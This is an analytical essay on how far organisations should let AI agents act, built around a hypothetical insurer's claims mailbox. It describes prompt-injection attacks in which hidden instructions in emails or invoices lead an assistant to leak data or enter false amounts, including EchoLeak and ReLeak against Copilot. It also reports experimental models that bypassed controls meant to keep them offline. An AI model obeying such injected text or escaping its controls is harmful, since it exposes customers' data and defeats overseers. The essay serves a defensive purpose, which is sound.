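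Hegseth builds the whole strategy on this idea. Teams are to give operators AI and gather feedback "within days not years". If the idea is right, an insurer that waits for controls to mature will still be inexperienced when it starts, and will make its early mistakes with a more powerful agent.

An agent may not have to act, however, for people to learn from it. Green was among a few hundred soldiers and civilians in an Army pilot that offered agents able to plan and carry out work, and used them to organise about 60,000 pages of laws and regulations so that other agents could search them. People can get plenty of experience from real jobs like this one, done with real tools, where an error would mislead colleagues but wouldn't send anything to anyone outside.

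Learning by doing also requires the people who could correct mistakes to find out about them. In insurance, complaints reveal only some of the mistakes in claims. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but one who is overpaid by £300 probably won't, and one who is underpaid by £300 may never find out. An insurer that counted complaints might see fewer of them while its agent learned to underpay people slightly. To learn from an agent that settles claims itself, the insurer would have to recheck a random sample of finished claims by hand, which requires handlers who still know how to assess them.

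### Delay has victims too

The fourth argument is more than an excuse for impatience, because cautious managers tend to undercount the harm caution does. When a family waits an extra week for a working kitchen, there is no record of the harm and nobody to blame, as there would be after a wrong payment.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a department that loses staff while holding back on AI could end up in the "worst of both worlds", with too few people to do the work without AI and no means of doing it with AI. Many public offices are in that position. If they require a person to send every reply, some replies go unsent when no staff are available.

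The insurer could calculate whether delays cost more than the agent's errors. If it receives 400 claims a day and waiting for a handler costs each claimant £20 in takeaway meals and trips to the launderette, the delay costs £8,000 for each day's claims. Suppose each error the agent makes beyond what the handlers would have made costs £2,000 to put right. At one extra error in 1,000 claims, the errors cost £800 a day, so deploying the agent at full speed is much better. At one in 100, they cost £8,000 a day, and the two policies break even.

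The numbers are invented, but the structure is useful because it turns a quarrel about attitudes into a question about an error rate. It applies only if the human step causes the delay, which isn't so if everyone is waiting for the plumber. An average also doesn't account for an attacker who gets the agent to make the same mistake 400 times in one night, or show that the claimants who save £20 are different people from the one whose valid claim the agent refuses.

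### From the Pentagon to an insurer or a benefits office

Companies make the same case, especially those that sell agents. In August 2026 Salesforce announced that its agents were cleared to handle sensitive unclassified military information, and called this a step beyond chatbots to "autonomous AI execution". Military Times' *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (2026) quotes Bill Pessin, a senior vice president at Salesforce, as saying the agents would let Army personnel staff "focus more on the complex, career-defining decisions". He may be right, but Salesforce has a financial interest in persuading customers of this.

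The customer in this case, the Army's Human Resources Command, is the military's closest equivalent to a benefits office and handles more than 1,500 personnel cases a day. The agents will answer routine questions around the clock, summarise case histories and look up policy. Salesforce estimates savings of about $6 million a year, with the agents handling over 55 million conversations a month. That would be about 1,200 conversations for every case, so the 55 million looks more like capacity than expected demand. Even though the department has been told to act as if it were at war, the agents' announced duties do not include deciding anyone's case. Answering a soldier directly still counts as acting, because the soldier may miss a deadline after a wrong answer that no colleague saw.

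Much of the military argument does not apply to civilian work. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which makes sense if an enemy can exploit a month's delay and the loss could be irreparable. The insurer's competitors can take its customers, but usually over several renewal seasons. A benefits office has no competitors that could overtake it during a six-month trial, and its claimants can't go elsewhere if the trial goes badly. The argument about compounding leads is close to irrelevant there.

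The argument that delay does harm is stronger in a benefits office than in the Pentagon's own offices, because people without savings are waiting for the money. But it supports fast approvals more than fast refusals. An agent that approves clear-cut applications at once relieves hardship, and the office can absorb the occasional wrong payment, whereas refusing applications at once creates hardship faster than a person could. A benefits office that accepted every argument in this section would still have good reason to send every refusal to a member of staff.

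### The critics' reply, and an answer to it

The best-informed objection comes from people who want the Pentagon to succeed with AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published on the defence site War on the Rocks in August, call the removal of barriers long overdue. But they argue that the Barrier Removal Board can waive rules without fixing shortages of skilled staff, computing power, usable data and independent evaluation. They also point to slow security approvals. An engineer may wait most of a year for a clearance, and an approval can take twelve to eighteen months, while models change every few weeks.

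Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a new model and work around it if nobody has had time to find out how it fails. They note that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects. Their claim that it has made no statements about the projects' status goes too far, since officials constantly quote GenAI.mil's user numbers and announced the launch of Agent Network in June, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. However, neither the user numbers nor the launch shows that the projects work.

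Their remedy is to make building capacity a pace-setting project in its own right, with a budget and two years to show results. Security approvals would become provisional by default, but tests of whether a model does what its vendor claims would stay compulsory. They write that "none of this slows the pace-setting projects".

Supporters of speed have a fair answer to that last claim. Kane and Chaudhry say that a model never measured against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell", but they also say that the department can't currently staff the tests. Requiring tests that nobody is available to run will delay deployment in targeting, and Kane and Chaudhry would do better to defend that delay. An earlier article in War on the Rocks (2025) made a broader argument: if trust depends on technical assurance and that assurance proves hard to obtain, the military may pay for systems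 it can never fully field. The alternative is to let operators judge the systems by using them. Kane and Chaudhry's own example partly supports this. The Patriot air defence system had decades of testing behind it, yet in 2003 Patriot batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

People can use a bad tool enthusiastically, so usage is an unreliable measure of quality. GenAI.mil's two million users in a week show that staff find it convenient, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the answers were wrong, and people who trust a tool too much are likely to be among its keenest adopters. Some who share Hegseth's impatience don't go as far as the memorandum on this point. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the department to accept more operational risk but to modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them.

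The war with Iran was a chance to show that the military learns things from using AI that it can't learn from testing. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and that the question was no longer "whether it works". Yet the latest public comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024, when Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and the analysts 84%. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were right. Maven may have improved enormously since 2024, but a department that justifies speed by how much it learns should know how accurate the system was in the war.

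## The case for widening an agent's permissions step by step

Supporters of a third position, graduated autonomy, would require that kind of measurement before each new permission. Both camps already accept widening permissions in steps to some extent. The five security agencies recommend it, and US Army Cyber Command, which serves a department ordered to move quickly, practises it.

On this view, an organisation doesn't have to choose between drafting and full speed because it can grant permissions in small steps. According to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, most teams give agents either full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, or read-only access, which wastes most of their value. Amazon has an interest in this argument because it sells a product for granting access between these extremes, but an insurer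 can still trust its agent with a £20 refund without trusting it with a £20,000 payment.

Many organisations already use agents for more than drafting but keep them under limits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government. They found that organisations commonly used internal agents whose work staff can review, and customer-facing agents with narrow duties and strict limits. They thought it was not yet clear how a flexible, highly autonomous agent would be useful in dealing with outsiders.

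The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) compares widening an agent's permissions to giving a new employee more duties as trust grows. But it notes that an agent, unlike an employee, has no legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect. Fear of dismissal or prosecution deters a new clerk from emptying the claims account, but it can't deter an agent, so the insurer has to make the worst actions impossible.

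### Setting the limits

Singapore has published the fullest official account of how to widen an agent's permissions step by step. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the voluntary framework, and a minister launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), last updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and tries to identify where human attention matters most.

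An organisation first sorts the agent's possible actions. IMDA separates what makes a failure severe, such as access to sensitive data or irreversible actions, from what makes one likely, such as a complicated task or exposure to material from outsiders. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves the simplest 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates.

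These tiers make the sorting look easier than it is. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but someone who tricks a help desk into resetting a colleague's password can read that colleague's files, and resetting the password again doesn't undo that.

The next step is to enforce the limits in the systems the agent connects to. Like Safin and Balta, IMDA prefers this to relying on instructions in the prompt. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also recommends hard limits outside the agent's reasoning, because defences against prompt injection are still immature. It recommends software that detects attacks as a supplement.

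Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, applies this to its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details and blocks anything outside the director's limits. The agent sees only reference codes for employees, so no malicious instruction can make it reveal a salary. It could presumably still approve a false expense claim within the margin.

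### Separating the reader from the actor

The Frontier Model Forum also describes what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, so one proposal is to let any single agent have at most two.

A claims mailbox has all three, because strangers write to it, it contains bank details, and customers expect replies. The insurer could separate them by using two agents. A reading agent opens the emails but can't send or pay anything. It fills in a form with fixed fields and passes it to an acting agent, which never sees the email. Reid and colleagues give an example of such a form for insurance claims, with fields for the claim number, policy number, date, amount and supporting documents. The form has no field for an instruction to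 forward the last ten emails to a stranger.

The documents field is a weak point, since an invoice can contain hidden instructions just as an email can. The insurer would have to give the acting agent a file number instead of the file. The form would also accept a false amount. If an email leads the reading agent to enter £480 for a £180 repair, the acting agent will receive what looks like a valid claim for £480. Separating the agents stops an outsider from choosing what the acting agent does, but the insurer needs another way to check the amount.

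That is one reason to require human approval above a threshold. IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include sending messages and making payments. Read strictly, this would put the insurer back under a drafting-only rule. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is how graduated autonomy normally works. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default. How reliably human approvers catch errors is a separate empirical question.

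### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

Without rules for changing them, these limits would be just another fixed policy. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out unusually explicit ones. Each skill moves separately from observing, to drafting in isolation, to drafting for approval, to acting alone. The main measure is the correction rate, the number of outputs a person had to correct divided by the number in the batch. An agent moves up in a skill only if:

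1. its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
2. the rate is also below a fixed ceiling;
3. enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, where a reliable one exists;
4. a person authorises the change.

Moving down needs no authorisation. The system demotes the agent automatically if corrections exceed a limit or its inputs become too unfamiliar.

Taken literally, the first condition could never be met by an agent that needed no corrections from the start, since its correction rate couldn't fall. More seriously, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge, a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend planting errors from time to time to see whether reviewers notice. They work for a company developing such a system, and their small pilot used another AI model to score outputs. The pilot didn't promote or demote any agents, so it provides no evidence that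 agents promoted under these rules are safe.

The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) offers sample thresholds for giving an agent more authority. Over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer, its error rate must be below 0.5% when it changes something, people must override it less than 3% of the time, and there must be no large anomalies. This test is weaker than it looks, because an agent with a true error rate of 1%, twice the limit, has about a one-in-eight chance of making no more than two errors in 500 operations and so meeting the error requirement.

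### From drafts to payments at the insurer

For the claims mailbox, the whole procedure might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent does alone | Limits built into the systems | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Summarises claims, writes replies, fills in refund forms | Cannot send or pay | 300 refund forms in a row without an error |
| Small refunds | Refunds overpaid premiums of up to £25 | Only to the card the customer used, at most 40 a day | Three months of live refunds, plus the tests for payments |
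| Payments | Pays burst-pipe claims of up to £500 | Only to an account on file for 60 days, at most 20 an hour | None, because larger claims and all refusals stay with handlers |

The drafting stage is useful because every form that a handler accepts or corrects is evidence of how well the agent performs. But a handler who sees the agent's answer first may simply agree with it, so for a random tenth of refunds, the handler should decide before seeing the agent's form.

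Refunds come next because the limits can make them nearly harmless. Whatever an email tells the agent, a refund to the original card can't reach a stranger, and the insurer can lose at most £1,000 a day. The insurer therefore needs less evidence before allowing them. By the calculation behind its 3,000-claim trial, 300 refunds without an error suggest an error rate below 1%. At £25 a refund, errors would then cost at most 25p per refund on average.

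Payments of £500 need the stricter tests already described. An error rate of one in 1,000 would cost the insurer an average of up to 50p per payment. Because these payments are twenty times larger, the insurer needs about ten times as much evidence to keep its average loss in the same range. The hourly cap stays in place however good the record becomes, because the average loss is a poor guide to losses from attacks.

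The insurer also writes down what will narrow the agent's permissions. The agent could go back to only drafting the same day after one successful attack, a rise in errors in the weekly sample that handlers recheck, or a change to the model or its tools. IMDA lists such changes among the triggers for a new review, along with changes in the business and in the law.

### Certificates from outside

In this scheme the insurer examines its own agent and profits when the agent passes. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates as a remedy. A developer would submit a working agent to an independent body, along with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and issue a certificate stating the maximum level for that agent in that environment. A new tool or setting could invalidate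 the certificate, although renewal after a minor change might be quick. Feng and colleagues suggest that government institutes, non-profits or companies could do the certifying.

With such a certificate, the insurer would know whether a purchased agent stops to ask for approval, but not whether it assesses claims correctly. An agent that always sought approval could keep its certificate even if it recommended the wrong payment every time. The insurer would still need to run its own trials, and an outside body would have to examine those too before vouching that the agent is fit to pay claims.

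### What US banks did after the OpenAI incident

Banks are the best recent example of organisations narrowing agents' permissions. Reuters reported on 23 November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents (published by BNN Bloomberg as *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) and by Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*). During cybersecurity tests in July, experimental OpenAI models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and got into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. No bank was affected, but several set up teams to find out how the models had done it and whether their own systems had similar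 weaknesses.

Reuters relied on unnamed banking and industry sources, and more of them confirmed some measures than others.

| What the banks are doing | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Cutting what agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems, and improving detection of harmful activity | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect a faulty agent and identify the processes it created | Four |
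| Studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials | Four |
| Testing, reinforcing or extending existing access controls | Three |
| Restricting agents' credentials and keeping test environments away from daily banking | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can run, and putting passwords and records out of their reach | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
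| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

The backup processes matter because a kill switch is of little use if pressing it stops the bank from processing loans. Storing records where an agent can't change them preserves the evidence of what it did. According to one source, written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions, which is the argument for building limits into the systems it connects to.

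The banks narrowed their agents' permissions without limiting them to drafting. According to Hindustan Times, all the major US banks deploy agents, including in payments and transactions. They are stricter with outside agents, which they had already been blocking from customer accounts. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, called letting in outside agents indiscriminately "just too risky".

The report doesn't show how much the banks' agents do without approval. Some had started cautiously. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* described an agent at the bank BNY in 2025 that wrote fixes for security flaws but asked a manager before applying them. The banks reacted sensibly to somebody else's accident, but graduated autonomy also requires a rule, written beforehand, for when to widen permissions again. The sources don't mention any threshold for doing so.

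### Objections from both sides

Cautious critics expect the thresholds to drift upward. A claims manager with a backlog will ask for a £50 refund limit, then £100, and each request will look small beside the last. Repeated testing also makes it easier for agents to gain permissions. The agent with a 1% error rate has a one-in-eight chance of meeting the 0.5% limit on a single attempt, but a better than even chance of meeting it at least once in six monthly attempts. If agents can fail without penalty and passing is permanent, mediocre ones will eventually get through. The blog tianpan.co concedes that promotion is irreversible in practice, because demotion damages trust.

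Automatic demotion is a good answer in principle, since the same agent would probably fail its next test. But it works only if handlers can take over the refunds again. Once the insurer has moved those handlers to other jobs, its managers will be tempted to adjust the limit instead of demoting the agent.

Another objection is that permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the insurer lets its agent read emails, then update customers' bank details, and later pay small claims into the account on file. Each step passes its test, but together they allow a stranger to change a customer's account number by email and collect the customer's claim payments. This is why the payments stage requires an account that has been on file for 60 days. Weber and Taneja's rules apply to each skill separately and would not reveal this risk. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120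 groups of three, so the insurer has to review the whole set whenever it adds one.

This is harder still when several agents work together. Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents may not form a safe system, because some failures emerge only after many rounds of interaction. They recommend testing the assembled system in a sandbox, starting with few agents and feeding it corrupted messages and broken tools. This answers the objection in principle, but each step then takes more resources than the simple division into stages suggests.

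People who favour full speed object that approval steps lose most of the benefit. If all of Dayos's requests took equally long and only the 60% that the agent resolves became instant, the whole workload would go at most two and a half times as fast. Reid and colleagues also propose capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing agents when reviewers reach the cap. The Frontier Model Forum admits that tight permissions make agents less useful. For example, granting access for one task and revoking it afterwards is safer, but awkward for an agent that has to update a calendar every morning.

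New models make the delay worse. If the insurer gets a new version every two months and each version restarts at drafts, no agent will ever complete three months of refunds. The insurer could keep an old version for longer, or test the new one on past claims overnight and start it at its predecessor's stage. The overnight test is a reasonable check for ordinary errors, but a much weaker test for vulnerability to attacks, because nobody designed the old emails to fool the new model.

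### Where the three positions part

Supporters of all three policies could accept most of these facts and still disagree about what the insurer should do. Their disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How much harm does a drafting-only rule prevent, and can controls on an acting agent prevent as much? Restraint is worth most if people catch bad drafts and software limits fail.
2. How much output does an organisation lose by stopping at drafts? If the loss is small, there is little reason to take the risk of letting agents act, whether at once or by stages.
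3. Do rivals gain when one organisation holds back? Full speed needs those gains to be large and lasting, while a gradual approach needs a delay of some months to be affordable.
4. What does each policy do to institutional capacity? Supporters of restraint expect handlers to keep their skills by doing the work, and supporters of speed expect organisations to learn by using agents. Widening permissions by stages requires people who can still take the work back.
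5. Can shared rules ease the pressure to deploy? An insurer that fears its competitors might choose differently if they had to observe the same limits.

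## How much harm a drafting-only rule prevents

Under a drafting-only rule, the insurer's agent can't forward emails to a stranger, pay a claim or delete a record, even if a prompt injection succeeds completely. The rule prevents these harms almost entirely, no matter how good the model is. The main exception is a tool with side effects, like the Canadian ticketing system in which some replies closed the case.

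The rule also slows the spread of errors. A handler who sends every letter personally can send only a few hundred a day, so an error that might have reached ten thousand customers overnight reaches far fewer before somebody complains.

Under a drafting-only rule, private data can still leak while the agent reads, a false summary can mislead the handler who decides the claim, and a handler can sign a false draft.

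### Leaks from assistants that only read

For many offices, the nearest thing to a drafting-only agent is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered a flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract private data from Copilot by sending a single email. The recipient didn't have to open the message or click on anything, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Copilot scanned the mailbox in the background, followed instructions hidden in the email and retrieved sensitive material from internal files.

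Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss blamed the basic design of agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted material together. Microsoft took five months to fix the vulnerability because it found more problems after a first attempt in April. Microsoft said no customers were affected. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total".

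The same kind of flaw could expose customers' data at the insurer. A stranger writes to the claims mailbox, and a handler later asks the agent to summarise the morning's post. The agent reads the stranger's message along with the rest, and other customers' bank details leave the company while it prepares the summary. Nobody has to press send, because office software routinely exchanges data with other servers and a leak can travel the same way. The handler's approval can't prevent this, since the data leaves before there is a draft to approve. The insurer can't take back a leaked medical report, so letting an agent read messages can do damage as permanent as a wrong payment.

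EchoLeak was one of several such flaws. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes another, which needed one click from the victim. In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs published three more, collectively named ReLeak, that needed no clicks. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November, and that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign", but Cato knew of no real attacks.

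Researchers disclosed five flaws in one product within eighteen months, and neither EchoLeak nor any of the three zero-click ReLeak flaws has a known victim. This is strong evidence that a read-only assistant can leak data, but it shows little about how often that happens. The lack of known victims is somewhat less reassuring than it seems, because in EchoLeak, Copilot hid the source of its instructions, which would have made a real theft hard to trace.

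An assistant can also read too much without any attacker. In early 2026, a bug made Copilot summarise emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite "confidential" labels that should have kept it out, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. The harm was probably slight, but the labels didn't work for any company that relied on them to keep Copilot away from its secrets.

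### Summaries that mislead the person who decides

Suppose the insurer's policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. The customer writes that the pipe burst on Tuesday and mentions in passing an old stain on the ceiling below. If the agent's summary reads "long-standing leak", the handler refuses a valid claim. A fraudster could get an invalid claim paid by submitting an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to report the damage as already inspected. In both cases a person makes the decision, as the rule requires, and the records show nothing unusual.

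Documented cases of a manipulated summary misleading an official are hard to find. EchoLeak makes the danger plausible, since an email that can get an assistant to collect files can presumably also get it to write something untrue. The best evidence on honest mistakes comes from medicine. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up consultations, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This suggests that human approval can be more than a formality. But the paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

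Omissions matter more in a summary than in most documents because a summary is meant to leave things out. A handler who reads only the summary can catch an odd statement about the ceiling but can't tell if the ceiling was left out. Judges in England and Wales are better protected because they must read the underlying documents themselves, but they still do much of the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

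### False statements that people sign

The longest list of false AI drafts that people approved comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on content invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The legal-technology company Vaquill reported that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

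The total tripled in under ten months, but more lawyers now use AI and judges know what to look for, so the increase doesn't measure how much more careless lawyers became. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the filings that AI helped to write, and it omits fabrications that courts missed.

Penalties vary widely. In a California case from May 2026, the court fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing one invented case. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Alabama attorney had to pay the opposing side more than $55,000 for time spent dealing with fabrications, and that the court recommended the state bar find the attorney incompetent to practise. The opposing side pays for the checking until a court orders reimbursement.

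These errors were easy to catch. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes citations that lead nowhere from those that lead to a real case with a different name. A reader can catch the first kind with a search and the second by glancing at the case's first page. Finding that a real, correctly cited case doesn't support the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read it. If lawyers skip the search when their professional licences are at stake, a claims handler is unlikely to do the reading.

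An organisation's layers of review can fail too. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on the welfare system that it had commissioned from the Australian firm of the consultancy Deloitte. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Neither Deloitte nor the government department noticed before publication. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had raised the alarm (Newsday, 2025).

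Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In a revised version of the report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system and said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but then readers can fairly ask why the references were included. Fortune (2025) later reported similar problems with a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

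In all these cases someone outside had both the knowledge and a motive to check, but most of the insurer's customers don't. If the insurer refuses to cover kitchen floors by citing a "clause 14(b)" that isn't in the policy, one customer will look it up and complain, and several others will pay for the floor themselves. False drafts are therefore likely to do more hidden harm in an insurer's letters than in court filings, and the handler who signs the letters is nearly the last check.

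### How well people catch wrong advice

Researchers usually study this question by planting errors in the advice and counting how many go uncaught. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

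Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than an office would tolerate in a real product, so the figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. The first ten suggestions are still worrying for the insurer. It hopes for a run of good drafts, but such a run may also lead a handler to stop checking them.

Training doesn't reliably fix this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Those who got unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who got deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%.

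Two larger experiments tested ordinary clerical judgement, which is closer to claims work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag them. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. At the insurer, handlers can send a draft with one click but usually have to write a new letter if they reject it, so the software's design gives them a reason to accept the draft.

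Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the other experiment, in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong grade. Some were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. Teachers in both groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often, but they were much less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI. If claims handlers behave like these teachers, they will catch drafts that pay too much about as often as they do now but miss more drafts that wrongly refuse a claim, so the rule would protect the insurer's money better than it protects customers.

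Both experiments also suggest that organisations will tend to pick the wrong reviewers. Beck and colleagues found that the people best at detecting errors were sceptical of AI. In the other experiment, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, more highly qualified and confident with technology. A manager choosing someone to run the new claims agent would probably pick someone like those teachers.

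The insurer also can't count on uncertain handlers to ask for help. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by French and Italian researchers. Access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The AI must have been wrong most of the time for accuracy to fall so far, so the drop is weak evidence about good models. But the fall in "I don't know" answers is a concern for any procedure that relies on handlers to refer difficult claims upwards.

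### Approval as a habit

The best data on approval comes from programmers who use agents, because they see more approval requests than almost anyone else. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

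Anthropic therefore ran a better test with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

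Anthropic published this to justify replacing most of those requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, constant indifference would not easily explain a decline from 17% to 5% within the same experiment. Indifference that grew with the number of requests could explain it, but that is roughly what approval fatigue means.

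People do much better when requests are few and in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). They blocked the majority, but they had only 18 decisions to make and nothing else to do.

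Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask me", and this group let through more unwanted actions than the group that approved everything case by case. Of the 148 that got through, 133 did so because the participant said yes when asked. This supports a drafting-only rule, because the organisation decides once that the agent may not send, and a tired person can't change that decision later. But a person must still approve the content of each draft, as under an "ask me" rule, four hundred times a day.

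Many users end up turning off approval requests. The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically, and in 31 the approval request hadn't shown what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, so managers could easily misread it. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a "send all" button, which would abolish the drafting-only rule in practice.

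A claims letter is easier to judge than a computer command, and the same programmers who approve 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Handlers reading letters should therefore do better than 13.6%, by an amount that depends largely on how many letters they get.

### Four hundred drafts and one handler

Drafts multiply because they take almost no effort to produce. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never got a reply from anyone. Staff seldom used the drafts, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but the unused ones still added to what they had to review. A doctor can ignore a draft without consequence, but a claims handler has to answer the customer,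 and using the draft is the quickest way to do it.

Suppose one handler has 400 minutes a day for review, enough for 40 drafts at ten minutes each or 400 at one minute each. Suppose also that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and that the handler catches 90% of these errors at ten minutes per draft and 20% at one minute. These rates are invented, though 20% is more generous than the result of Anthropic's test.

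| | 40 drafts, ten minutes each | 400 drafts, one minute each | 400 drafts, ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers needed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the handlers catch | 1.8 | 4 | 18 |
| Errors that reach customers | 0.2 | 16 | 2 |

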